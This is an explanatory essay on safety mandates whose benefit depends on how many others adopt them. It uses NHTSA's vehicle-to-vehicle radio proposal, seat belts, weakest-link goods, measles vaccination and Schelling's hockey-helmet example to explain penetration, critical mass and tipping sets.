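# Safety mandates whose benefit depends on how many others adopt them

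## What it means for a safety measure to depend on other adopters

Some safety measures protect the people who adopt them only if others have adopted them too. A seat belt protects its wearer even if nobody else on the road wears one, but a radio that warns of approaching cars can warn only of cars that carry a matching radio. Regulators of cars, aircraft, trains, ships and telephone networks have all had to deal with measures like the radio, and a rule that works for seat belts can work badly for them.

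Two cars approach a blind intersection from different streets, with a building on the corner between them. Only the first has a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, which exchanges position, speed, heading and braking data with other equipped cars over a short range. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), once proposed requiring V2V in every new car. Its proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), gives the range as 300 metres or more in every direction. V2V can reveal a car around a corner that no camera or radar could detect, but only if that car also has a radio. Here, the second car can neither receive the first car's signal nor send its own, so the first car's radio makes its owner no safer in this encounter.

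A seat belt, by contrast, protects its wearer whatever the other driver is wearing. NHTSA estimated in *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) that lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars and by 60 percent in the front seats of light trucks. A belt also helps in a collision with a tree, where a V2V radio is no use. This limits how many deaths V2V could prevent. NHTSA's rule would have covered only light vehicles. By its count, collisions between them made up 3.4 million, or 62 percent, of the 5.5 million crashes a year that US police reported in 2010–2013, but caused only 7,325, or 22 percent, of about 33,020 deaths.

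### Four patterns

The seat belt is an *own-benefit measure*, meaning that it protects its adopter whatever others do, so nobody gains by waiting for others to go first. The label is a slight simplification, because an unbelted person can strike others in the same car. According to *Seat belts*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an unbelted rear passenger raises the belted driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by 137 percent compared with a belted passenger. Still, a wearer gets most of a belt's benefit even if nobody else wears one.

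Some people don't adopt a safety measure even when it protects them. Observers for NHTSA (2026) found that 91.3 percent of adults in front seats wore belts in 2025, but among people who died in cars and light trucks in 2023 and whose belt use was known, 49 percent were unbelted. Belt use is higher in states where police may stop a car for an unworn belt alone, though those states may differ in other ways too. Governments compel measures that protect the adopter because people neglect their own safety. The case for compelling V2V is different because even a buyer who is careful about their own safety may correctly decide that the radio is not yet worth buying.

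Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication is a *cooperative measure*, one that protects only when the other party in an encounter carries compatible equipment. When researchers put V2V devices on about 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012–2014, they found that the industry's published standards left too much room for interpretation, and they had to write extra protocols before the devices could exchange messages. Some warnings need more than two equipped vehicles. NHTSA noted that the warning against overtaking into oncoming traffic needs three.

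A cooperative system has a *sender*, which broadcasts the vehicle's position, and a *receiver*, which picks up broadcasts from other vehicles and warns the driver. A vehicle can have one without the other, and some in Ann Arbor had only a sender. The driver of such a vehicle gets no warnings, but other drivers get warnings about it, and its owner benefits when one of them brakes in time.

The benefit of a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio depends on *penetration*, the share of a fleet, or of all relevant parties, that has adopted a measure. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, started from the observation that many products become more useful to each user as the number of other users grows. A *network externality* is the gain that one party's adoption brings to other adopters, which the adopter does not consider when deciding. For example, a driver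 who buys a V2V radio makes every other V2V owner slightly safer but is not compensated for that benefit.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), the notice that began the V2V rulemaking, conceded that early buyers would see no immediate safety benefit. It concluded that no single manufacturer would have a reason to build cars that could communicate if no other cars could. The benefit grows as more cars have the technology. Suppose a radio costs $200 and would be worth $1,000 to its owner if every car had one, and suppose its value is proportional to penetration. The radio is a bad purchase until penetration reaches 20 percent, after which it is a good one, and each new buyer makes it more valuable to the next. That 20 percent is the *critical mass*, the penetration above which further parties find adoption worth its cost without being compelled. (NHTSA uses the phrase more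 loosely, for the point at which significant safety benefits begin.) The economist Thomas Schelling's work on interdependent choices helps to answer whether a fleet can get past such a threshold unaided.

A *weakest-link measure* is one that a single non-adopter can undo for everyone, because harm can enter wherever protection is missing. If one tenant in a block of flats props the street door open, it hardly matters how many others lock it. The term comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke against the sea. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so if inhabitant *i* builds to height *g*ᵢ, everyone's protection is *G* = min(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ).

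The incentive to adopt early is more interesting here than it looks. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, takes two parties, each of whom chooses an effort *x*ᵢ that costs *c*ᵢ per unit, and each of whom receives *v*ᵢ if the system holds. Under the weakest-link rule it holds with probability *P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)), so party 1's expected payoff is

*P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂))·*v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁.

Each party has a maximum level of effort that is worth the cost to it. Up to that level, it will match the other party's effort but not exceed it, since extra effort costs money without raising the lower of the two. The two can therefore remain at any equal level of effort from zero, where neither has a reason to start, up to the lower of their two maximums.

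When the lowest contribution sets the outcome (the weakest-link case), it helps if one party moves first and the other can see it. The first party knows the second will match its level, so both settle on the highest level that each would choose if the other did too. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding (leaving the cost to others) in the weakest-link case. However, their subjects took turns, which makes matching easiest, so the result is weaker evidence about parties who decide simultaneously or in secret. Varian shows that when costs differ between parties, reliability falls as the group grows, because the party with the highest cost sets the level and a larger group is more likely to include a high-cost party.

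Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects to the island example. Suppose the island is a square that two owners split down the middle, so each has two sides' worth of coast to protect. An owner who distrusts the neighbour can add a wall along the boundary, so that neglect on one half no longer floods the other. This raises that owner's cost by half, and it is wasteful, because the two owners build five lengths of wall where a shared dyke would need four. The objection is a good one, and it suggests a practical test. Before treating a measure as weakest-link, a regulator can check whether a careful party could protect itself alone, and at what cost.

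With two parties and no inner wall, Anarchia is just like the blind intersection, because neither party gains unless both act. With a hundred parties, the two cases differ. If 99 of 100 islanders build dykes, the island still floods, but if 99 of 100 cars have V2V radios, each of those 99 can get warnings about 98 of the 99 other cars it could meet.

The fourth pattern is *vaccination*, where other people's adoption lowers the adopter's own need. One measles case infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, according to *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2025; updated November 2026), an explainer from the health-policy organisation KFF. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one person on average, so 92 to 94 percent of people (11 in 12 to 17 in 18) must be immune. Epidemiologists use a threshold of 95 percent, above which even an unvaccinated child is fairly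 safe.

The incentive to vaccinate is strongest for those who adopt first, while the disease is widespread, and it fades as the programme succeeds. In *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010) modelled a free, voluntary vaccine for a disease with parameters like those of measles, assuming that parents weigh only the risks to their own child. In the model, all of the first group of children get the vaccine. Coverage drops within two to five years because later parents can rely on the immunity of earlier children. It then stays fairly high if the disease is severe, but swings widely from one year's children to the next if the disease is mild.

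Real parents are less calculating than that. The US lost its measles elimination status in November 2026, and Michaud reports that 92.4 percent of children entering kindergarten had received both doses, down from 94.7 percent in 2011. State rates ranged from 75.2 percent in Idaho to 98.9 percent in West Virginia. Free riding may account for some of this, but *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, also lists trust, perceived risk, social norms and misinformation among the influences on uptake. An epidemiologist writing in NDTV's *US Loses Measles Elimination Status* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the vaccine worked so well that people forgot the disease. Those people are misjudging the risk rather than deliberately relying on others to vaccinate, though both behaviours follow from the vaccine's success. Either way, vaccination programmes tend to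 be easy to start and hard to keep at high coverage, while V2V has the opposite problem.

### Why cooperative measures are awkward for regulators

A *mandate* is a legal requirement to install a piece of equipment or follow a protocol. A seat belt mandate produces benefits from the first car that complies. A mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication imposes costs from the first car, but produces benefits only as other cars are equipped too. NHTSA put the cost of V2V at $135 to $301 per new vehicle and proposed a *phase-in*, a schedule by which a mandate covers a growing share of new or existing equipment, from 2021 to 2023. It expected benefits to be "quite low" in the first several years, and total benefits to overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032. It projected that by 2051 the mandate would save 955 to 1,321 lives a year, with benefits of $53 billion to $71 billion against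 costs of $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion.

The rule would have required the radios but not the warning software, so in estimating those benefits NHTSA had to assume that carmakers would voluntarily add warnings for crossing traffic and for left turns.

The delay comes mostly from how long cars last. A *retrofit*, which adds required equipment to vehicles or aircraft already in use, would shorten it, but NHTSA acknowledged in 2014 that it had no authority to make drivers retrofit their cars. Technology and rules can also change during a long wait. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that on-board sensors might match V2V's range before V2V had spread through the fleet, and the Automotive Safety Council, an industry group, thought the radio technology might be obsolete before it met its safety goals. NHTSA disagreed, arguing that sensors and radios complement each other. But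 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) withdrew the proposal after a newer V2V protocol had appeared and the Federal Communications Commission had changed the rules for the radio band.

Public acceptance is also a problem. US courts have held that a car-safety standard may be invalid if the public rejects the technology, and a cooperative mandate makes the earliest buyers pay for protection they will not get for years. Some of them may also worry that the radio lets others track them. An owner who switched it off for that reason would slightly reduce the protection of everyone else with a radio. NHTSA concluded that V2V could not deliver safety if buyers were free to decline it, but it still asked the public whether to allow an opt-out.

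A regulator considering a cooperative measure therefore has five questions to answer, and each is hard to answer without the ones before it.

1. How much protection does the measure give at each level of penetration?
2. Would adopters reach critical mass unaided, or does it take a mandate?
3. Which equipment should the rule require (sender, receiver or both), and of whom?
4. When should the requirement begin, how fast should the phase-in run, and should there be a retrofit?
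5. What can the regulator do about parties whom the rule cannot bind?

Legislators now face the same questions about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Withholding a dangerous capability only partly protects the public if a competitor releases a model that has it. Some developers have written safety promises that change depending on what their competitors do.

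## Calculating protection at each level of adoption

Before it could propose V2V radios for new cars, NHTSA had to estimate how many crashes the radios would prevent each year, including the many years in which most cars would not have one. Its method works for almost any cooperative measure. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), the study of costs and benefits behind the proposal, multiplied three numbers for each year:

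crashes prevented = target crashes × effectiveness × communication rate

*Target crashes* are crashes of the type the warnings address. *Effectiveness* is the share of those crashes that the warnings would prevent if every car had the full equipment. The *communication rate* is the chance that the two cars in a crash carry enough equipment between them to produce a warning. Estimating the benefit of seat belts requires equivalents of the first two numbers and the share of people who wear belts. The communication rate is harder to work out than that share because it depends on both cars.

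### Target crashes and effectiveness

NHTSA counted the benefits of just two warnings, which it thought only V2V could provide. An intersection warning alerts a driver to a car approaching from the side. A left-turn warning alerts a driver who is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car. NHTSA found 770,747 crashes a year of the intersection type and 291,651 of the left-turn type. Together, these 1.06 million crashes made up about 19 percent of all police-reported crashes in the US and killed 2,372 people a year.

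This count leaves out crashes in which a warning would probably have been useless because a driver had been drinking or a car had broken down or was already skidding. The agency dropped a left-turn crash if the turning car had such a problem. It dropped an intersection crash only if both cars had one, since one alert driver may be able to avoid the collision.

NHTSA estimated effectiveness with a computer simulation that compared crash rates with and without V2V. The estimates were 43 to 56 percent for intersection warnings and 37 to 63 percent for left-turn warnings. If every car were equipped, the two warnings would therefore prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year, but around half of the target crashes would still happen. In its 2023 withdrawal notice, NHTSA acknowledged that it had based its expectations about effectiveness on a single radio technology, dedicated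 short-range communications.

### Deriving the communication rate

Let *r* be the share of cars with a radio, and let *a* be the share that also have warning software. These shares differ because the software would have been voluntary. Assume for now that the two cars in a crash are drawn at random from the whole fleet.

In a left-turn crash, only the turning driver gets the warning. The turning car needs software, which has probability *a*, and the oncoming car needs only a radio, which has probability *r*. The communication rate is

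*a* × *r*.

In an intersection crash, either driver could brake, so software in either car will do. Both cars still need radios, which has probability *r*². From that, subtract the cases in which both cars have radios but neither has software, which has probability (*r* − *a*)². The result is

*r*² − (*r* − *a*)² = *a* × (2*r* − *a*).

If every radio comes with software, *a* equals *r* and both expressions become *a*². Equipping half the fleet then covers a quarter of the crashes.

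NHTSA used a longer version with separate terms for cars and light trucks, because they wear out at different speeds, but its terms add up to the same result. Putting the agency's forecasts of *r* and *a* into the short formulas reproduces its published rates to within a tenth of a percentage point.

| Year | Cars with a radio (*r*) | Cars with software (*a*) | Left-turn rate | Intersection rate | Crashes prevented |
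|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 10,094–13,763 |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 18.8% | 26.2% | 107,120–147,615 |
| 2034 | 73.9% | 56.0% | 41.4% | 51.4% | 215,016–297,890 |
| 2035 | 77.6% | 61.0% | 47.4% | 57.5% | 241,740–335,287 |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 73.7% | 81.6% | 349,914–487,561 |
| 2050 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 424,901–594,569 |

In 2030, for example, intersection warnings would prevent about 87,000 crashes (770,747 × 0.43 × 0.262) at the low end of the effectiveness range and about 113,000 at the high end. Left-turn warnings would prevent another 20,000 to 34,000. By then more than half of all cars would have a radio, but the country would get only about a quarter of the full benefit.

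The wait is long because a year's sales could replace only about a fifteenth of the fleet. The agency expected Americans to buy about 16 million new light vehicles in 2021, when about 242 million would be on the road. Every new car would have a radio from the third year, 2023, but the intersection rate would not pass 50 percent until 2034, the 14th year. The left-turn rate would pass it two years later.

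The agency expected the software to reach all new cars only in 2028, but this delay does not change the year in which the intersection rate passes 50 percent. If every radio had come with software from the start, the rate would have been simply *r*², or 48.7 percent in 2033 and 54.6 percent in 2034. Getting half the benefit takes a penetration of about 71 percent, the square root of one half. The missing software matters more in the early years. In 2025 it cuts the intersection rate from 7.5 percent to 2.6 percent.

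Because coverage is the square of the adoption rate, late adopters add far more coverage than early ones. Raising radio adoption from zero to 10 percent adds one percentage point of coverage, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent adds 19.

NHTSA used two rules to calculate how many crashes each model year would prevent. If a 2022 car and a 2030 car avoid a crash together, the first rule gives all the credit to the 2030 car, because the crash would have happened without it, and the second splits the credit between the two. Under the first rule, cars of model year 2022 would prevent 271 to 369 crashes over their lifetimes, with future crashes discounted at 3 percent a year. Under the second, they would prevent 4,006 to 5,506, about 15 times as many. Someone could choose the rule that makes early cars look like a bad investment or a good one, so an estimate for a single model year means little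 unless the rule is stated.

The number of target crashes can also change while adoption is growing. NHTSA modeled two scenarios for fully automated cars, which would avoid crashes without needing radios in other cars. In the faster scenario, half of new cars are fully automated by 2033, and target crashes fall by half by 2041. Multiplying the remaining target crashes by the intersection rate for each year gives a V2V benefit that peaks in 2037 at about 48 percent of its original ceiling and falls to about 17 percent by 2050. The agency called the scenarios purely hypothetical and thought it was unrealistically optimistic to assume that automated cars prevent every crash.

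### How well the square matches simulated traffic

Real traffic is more complicated than random pairs of cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used traffic recordings from intersections in four Chinese cities and from a dataset by the self-driving car company Waymo. For each road user, they measured how long another road user stayed hidden from view, giving more weight to moments when the two were close and moving fast relative to each other. They then assumed that some fraction of the vehicles could tell one another what their sensors detected.

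They reported the risk for the most exposed tenth of road users as a percentage of the risk with no connected vehicles. The table compares the simple average of these percentages across their twelve settings with the prediction from the square, 1 − *a*².

| Penetration | Risk left, predicted by the square | Risk left, average of twelve settings | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 89% | 85–93% |
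| 50% | 75% | 75% | 65–82% |
| 75% | 44% | 51% | 35–64% |
| 90% | 19% | 31% | 16–42% |
| 100% | 0% | 3% | 0–25% |

The square is surprisingly accurate up to half the fleet, given that it ignores roads and buildings. Above that, it overestimates protection. Wang and colleagues found that dense traffic needs higher penetration. In Changchun, where traffic was dense and vehicles often blocked each other's view, 42 percent of the risk between vehicles remained at 90 percent penetration. On a merging lane, about a quarter remained even when every vehicle was connected, because some vehicles were out of sight of all the others. NHTSA's radios should avoid this last problem because they broadcast a car's own position.

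On a highway, squaring the penetration rate can instead underestimate protection. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated a highway on which one car suddenly brakes hard. Drivers took 2.5 seconds to react without a warning and 0.75 seconds with one. Cars had V2X (vehicle-to-everything radio, which includes V2V), their own sensors, both, or neither. The chance of detecting a braking car grew roughly with the square of penetration for radios and roughly in proportion to penetration for sensors. Radios prevented more collisions than sensors only above about 20 percent penetration.

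Radios halved the number of collisions when about 55 percent of cars had them. At that level only about 30 percent of pairs can communicate (0.55²), so this is a larger reduction than the pair formula implies, probably because highway cars drive in chains. An equipped car can receive signals from a car two or more places ahead, which its sensors cannot detect, and when its driver brakes early, the unequipped driver behind also gets an earlier warning. Sensors alone halved collisions when 66 percent of cars had them, and radios and sensors together did so when 45 percent of cars had both.

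Low adoption helps less at intersections. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which radios cut intersection collisions by more than 20 percent only when every car had one. A regulator therefore needs a separate curve of protection against adoption for each type of crash, because a single figure for "V2V at 50 percent" would average together places where it does a lot and places where it does very little.

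The formula also treats a message as received whenever both cars have working equipment, but radios interfere with each other. *NS3Learn* (2026) simulated traffic with 1 to 100 percent of vehicles connected, and each connected vehicle sent ten messages a second. Fewer messages got through as the number of vehicles within range rose, so adoption can slightly reduce the value of each radio on a crowded road. Repeating messages makes up for much of this. If each message had an independent 60 percent chance of arriving, all five sent in half a second would fail only about 1 percent of the time. The chances are not independent, though, because a wall that blocks one message will probably block the next.

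Engineers can sometimes influence how steeply benefits depend on adoption. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (Baumann, Beyerer and Buck, 2024) proposes a way for automated cars to cooperate at narrow points in the road that gives some benefit at any adoption rate between 0 and 100 percent. The paper is mostly about traffic flow, so it does not help much with a blind corner.

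### Splitting the sender from the receiver

A radio without warning software is in effect just a sender. The formulas above therefore also answer a question about what to install first.

Suppose 30 percent of cars have both a sender and a receiver, and the other 70 percent have neither. Two cars can communicate only if both belong to the 30 percent, so coverage is 0.3², or 9 percent of encounters. If every car then gets a sender, but still only 30 percent have the receiver needed to issue a warning, an encounter goes without a warning only when neither car has a receiver. That has probability 0.7², or 49 percent, so coverage rises to 51 percent. For left-turn crashes, where only the turning driver can use the warning, coverage rises from 9 percent to 30 percent.

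The 51 percent relies on one generous assumption. NHTSA applied the same effectiveness whether one driver or both got an intersection warning, although two warned drivers are presumably safer than one.

The field test in Ann Arbor relied on senders in this way. According to slides from the U.S. Department of Transportation, researchers fitted 2,362 vehicles with "vehicle awareness devices", which only send. Another 289 got aftermarket devices that could also warn the driver, and 64 cars had built-in equipment that could do the same. These 353 vehicles form about 62,000 possible pairs with each other. Including the senders raises the number of pairs in which at least one driver could get a warning to about 896,000, more than 14 times as many.

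The same approach works in reverse, with a receiver in every car and senders in only a few. Wang and colleagues used traffic in Tianjin to compare this arrangement with the usual one, in which only connected vehicles receive each other's signals. They measured risk in milliseconds of exposure at maximum danger. With no connected vehicles, the figure for the most exposed tenth was 124. It fell to 43 in the usual arrangement at 75 percent penetration, and to 18 at just 25 percent penetration when every car could receive.

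By the pair formula, senders in 25 percent of cars and receivers in all of them should cover only about 44 percent of encounters (1 − 0.75²), but the risk in this simulation fell by 85 percent. The reduction was larger because these vehicles report everything their sensors detect, including pedestrians and cars with no sender, while NHTSA's radios would have announced only the car's own position and movement. One of these vehicles can therefore do the work of several such radios. The simulation left out lost and delayed messages, and Wang and colleagues had not yet worked out how to present the warnings to human drivers. The advantage at 25 percent remained under every change they made to the settings of their risk measure, but those changes did not alter the assumption that every ordinary car would have a receiver, which somebody would have to pay for.

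### When one gap is enough

A weakest-link measure follows a much harsher rule than the square. Suppose twenty firms share a warehouse, and each has its own outside door to the common floor. Burglars make ten attempts a year. If all twenty doors have good locks, eight of the ten attempts fail.

If nineteen firms fit locks, a burglar who walks around the building finds the twentieth door and gets in. The calculation has the same form as NHTSA's, with ten attempts, an effectiveness of 80 percent and a coverage rate:

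- 19 locks: 10 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 burglaries prevented
- 20 locks: 10 × 0.8 × 1 = 8 burglaries prevented

When nineteen firms have paid for locks, the locks prevent no burglaries. Adding the twentieth lock prevents eight burglaries a year, though it is no better than the others. An analyst who assumed that benefits grow in proportion to adoption would have wrongly predicted that nineteen locks prevent 7.6 burglaries a year.

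This table gives the share of harmful encounters that a measure covers at each level of adoption. For the cooperative measure, it assumes that either driver can act on a warning.

| Penetration | Own-benefit measure | Cooperative, adopters have both parts | Cooperative, all cars send and adopters also receive | Weakest link, twenty doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 51% | 0% |
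| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 91% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the column are correct only if the harm is certain to reach any gap. When nineteen of twenty doors have locks, a burglar who tries one at random will find it locked 95 percent of the time. If he tries five different doors, the chance that he misses the unlocked one is 75 percent, and if he tries ten it is 50 percent. With one gap among *n* doors and *m* different attempts, protection is 1 − *m*/*n*. Sea water presses on the whole dyke, so a single gap leaves no protection. Before putting zeros in a column like this one, a regulator should ask who or what might get through the gap, and how difficult each attempt is.

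Often the regulator knows only that each party has probably adopted. If each of the twenty firms has a 95 percent chance of having fitted a lock, independently of the others, the chance that all of them have is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For an even chance of full protection, each firm must be about 97 percent likely to have a lock. The required likelihood is lower when a measure needs fewer parties at once. It is about 71 percent per car for a warning that needs two equipped cars, and about 79 percent for the overtaking warning, which needs three.

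### Clusters of adopters

All the V2V rates so far assume that cars meet at random across the national fleet. NHTSA did not examine differences between regions, or between the driving patterns of old and new cars, because it did not expect them to affect the national rate. That expectation is hard to defend for a measure whose benefit grows with the square of the share of cars equipped.

Take two towns of equal size whose cars only ever meet cars from the same town. In both towns 30 percent of cars have V2V radios with software, so both get 9 percent coverage. Now move all the radios to one town, where penetration becomes 60 percent. Coverage there is 36 percent and in the other town it is zero, which averages 18 percent. The country has the same number of radios and twice the benefit. In general, when crashes are spread evenly between places, the national rate is the square of the average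 penetration plus the variance between places, so uneven adoption can only raise it. (The town with no radios may see the matter differently.)

The agency's early rates, which are based on fleet shares, could be too low or too high because crashes are not spread evenly. If new cars cover more miles than old ones, a new car meets other new cars more often than it would if all cars were driven equally, and the rates are too low. If the drivers who crash most tend to own old cars, the rates are too high.

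Clustering lowers average coverage when every car already has a sender. If 30 percent of cars in each town have receivers, coverage is 51 percent. If all the receivers are in one town, coverage is 84 percent there and zero in the other, for an average of 42 percent. A regulator should therefore concentrate complete sets, but spread receivers out when every car already has a sender.

A regulator can also create a cluster on purpose. Suppose 20 percent of a country's aircraft use its busy airports and 60 percent of close encounters happen there. Equipping a random 20 percent of aircraft with a cooperative system covers 4 percent of encounters. Requiring the system only on aircraft that use the busy airports covers at least 60 percent with the same number of units.

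Researchers who test V2V on real roads have had to cluster equipped vehicles to get any data. NHTSA's forecast fleet for 2021 had about 242 million light vehicles. If the 2,800 or so vehicles in the Ann Arbor test had been scattered at random across a fleet that size, each would have met another equipped vehicle about once in 86,000 encounters. *Safety Pilot Model Deployment* (Bezzina and Sayer, 2015) describes the test site as a "concentrated environment", and the team prepared a response plan in case there were too few V2V interactions. The team recruited drivers through the university's medical centre and the city's schools, and the Ann Arbor Observer's *More Smarter Cars* places the participants in the northeast quadrant of the city. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how the devices behave when equipped cars meet, but almost none about how often they would meet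 in the early years of a national mandate.

A pilot in Tampa recruited drivers who used the same expressway. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported 150,000 interactions with equipped vehicles in one phase and more than 22,000 warnings, some of them from roadside equipment. New York City's pilot used about 3,000 city fleet vehicles that often drove in three zones of Manhattan and Brooklyn, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). Talas, Opie and colleagues (2021), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3*, counted 12,255 forward-crash warnings over eight months of 2021, or roughly one per vehicle every two months. That count includes warnings that some devices logged without alerting the driver.

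It is unknown whether those warnings prevented any crashes. For privacy reasons, Talas and colleagues could not link police crash records to the equipped vehicles, so they had to use all 4,581 rear-end crashes in the city from January to September. They expected the equipped vehicles to affect that total only marginally compared with the pandemic and the city's other safety projects.

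## Deciding whether a mandate is needed

The curves in the last section show how much V2V protects a whole fleet. But drivers buy cars one at a time, and the first person to buy a radio pays the full price for a device that almost never exchanges a message. A regulator has to work out whether drivers deciding separately would ever buy enough radios to equip the fleet well.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* reported that professionals went without helmets out of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets made a player less effective. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't" and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's injury shook another player, Don Awrey, so badly that he promised to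 start wearing a helmet whatever people thought.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) used the example of Awrey, a hockey player who played without a helmet, to introduce either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He drew two curves, one showing how well a person does by adopting and the other how well that person does by not adopting, as the number of other adopters rises from none to everyone.

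In an invented league of 100 players, a player who wears a helmet loses 4 points overall, because slower play and teasing outweigh the added safety. He gains a tenth of a point for each other player who wears one, whether or not he does, because slower rivals are easier to beat. If 42 players wear helmets, each of them has 41 slower rivals and ends up a tenth of a point better off than if nobody wore one. Schelling called the size of the smallest group that gains in this way *k*, so *k* is 42 here. If all 100 wear helmets, each is 5.9 points better off. But however many others wear helmets, a player can gain 4 points by taking his off, so universal helmet use lasts only while somebody enforces it.

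Now suppose helmets don't slow anyone down, and the only drawback is looking timid. A player looks timid if he is one of five in a helmet, but not if he is one of 95. The curves now cross, because wearing a helmet is better only when enough other players wear one. There are two stable outcomes, one with no helmets and one with helmets on everybody. The league only has to get the number of players in helmets past the crossing point, after which they will keep their helmets on without being told. Schelling thought a case like this may need no coercion if people can be brought to expect the same choice from each other.

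The player's remark that nobody would mind a rule fits both cases, so the league would have to find out which one it faced before deciding whether referees should still be checking for helmets ten years later. A rule can also change what people infer from a choice. Schelling pointed out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet, since the league won't let him bat without it.

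### The critical-mass test

V2V is closer to the case with two stable outcomes, and the crossing point is its critical mass. An owner's benefit is roughly proportional to penetration. (Fleet coverage grows with the square of penetration because both cars in an encounter are uncertain. A buyer deciding about a radio knows that one of the two cars will have it.) If the device costs *c* and would be worth *b* to the buyer with every car equipped, it is worth *p* × *b* at penetration *p*. The buyer adopts when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, or

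*p* > *c* / *b*.

A hypothetical device costs $300 and would be worth $600 to its owner if every driver had one. Its critical mass is 300/600, or 50 percent. The table shows what happens when one more driver buys it. Drivers who already have the device gain as much in total from the new buyer as the new buyer gains from them.

| Penetration | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's gain after paying $300 | Gain to other owners | Gain to everyone |
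|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 | −$240 | $60 | −$180 |
| 25% | $150 | −$150 | $150 | $0 |
| 40% | $240 | −$60 | $240 | $180 |
| 50% | $300 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| 75% | $450 | $150 | $450 | $600 |

At adoption rates between 25 and 50 percent, each extra purchase makes drivers as a group better off, but the buyer loses money. This is the network externality described in the first section.

The test can also show that a mandate would be a mistake. If better cameras and radar reduced the device's value at full adoption from $600 to $250, requiring the $300 device would lose $50 per car. A mandate makes sense only if the device is worth its cost at full adoption and buyers are unlikely to reach critical mass on their own.

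If drivers dislike being tracked as much as they would dislike paying another $200, critical mass rises to 83 percent (500/600). People without the device may also benefit, as unequipped drivers did in the highway simulation. Suppose their benefit rises in proportion to adoption, reaching $150 when every car is equipped. Owners are still better off than they were before anyone had the device once more than half of all cars are equipped, but having the device is better than going without it only when more than two thirds are. At 60 percent, an owner is $60 better off and a driver without the device is $90 better off, so owners have a reason to give up the device even though they benefit from the arrangement.

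Buyers also have to guess future penetration, because the benefit depends on penetration over the years they own the car. Under NHTSA's forecast, someone who bought the $300 device in 2025 and kept it for ten years would see an average penetration of about 54 percent and slightly more than break even. That forecast is believable only because of the mandate. Without one, the buyer would have to predict how many other people will buy the device, and could not see how many already have. Schelling observed that a driver can count snow tires on other cars but can't easily tell who carries a tow chain, and a V2V radio is just as hard to see.

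### When moving a few parties moves the rest

The $300 example treats all buyers as identical, but a taxi driver who spends all day in city traffic might value the device at $3,000 and buy it at 10 percent adoption. If buyers differ enough, each group of adopters can make the device worth buying for the next.

*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies situations like this, in which one party's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. In one example with ten parties, a party that adopts gets one point for every other party that has adopted. A party that doesn't adopt gets a fixed amount, from 0.91 for party 1 and 1.82 for party 2 up to 9.1 for party 10. If nobody has adopted, no party wants to be the first.

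If party 10 adopts anyway, party 1 gets 1 point by adopting and 0.91 by not adopting, so it adopts too. With two adopters, party 2 gets 2 points by adopting instead of 1.82, so it also adopts. The same happens with each party in turn through party 9, which gets 9 points instead of 8.19. Party 10's adoption therefore leads all the others to adopt, and Heal and Kunreuther show that no other single party could have had this effect.

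Party 10 would never volunteer, because it gets 9 points when everyone adopts and 9.1 when nobody does. The other nine parties together gain about 40 points from universal adoption. A regulator who could compel party 10 alone, or pay it slightly more than 0.1 points, would not need a rule for the other nine.

Heal and Kunreuther call a group whose adoption would lead everyone else to adopt a tipping set. If all ten parties get 4 points for not adopting, any five of them form a tipping set. The set is larger when a lone adopter loses more, and smaller when each extra adopter adds more to everyone else's gain. If each party's adoption helps all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the parties whose adoption helps others most. On the road, those would be vehicles that meet a lot of traffic, such as buses, taxis and delivery vans.

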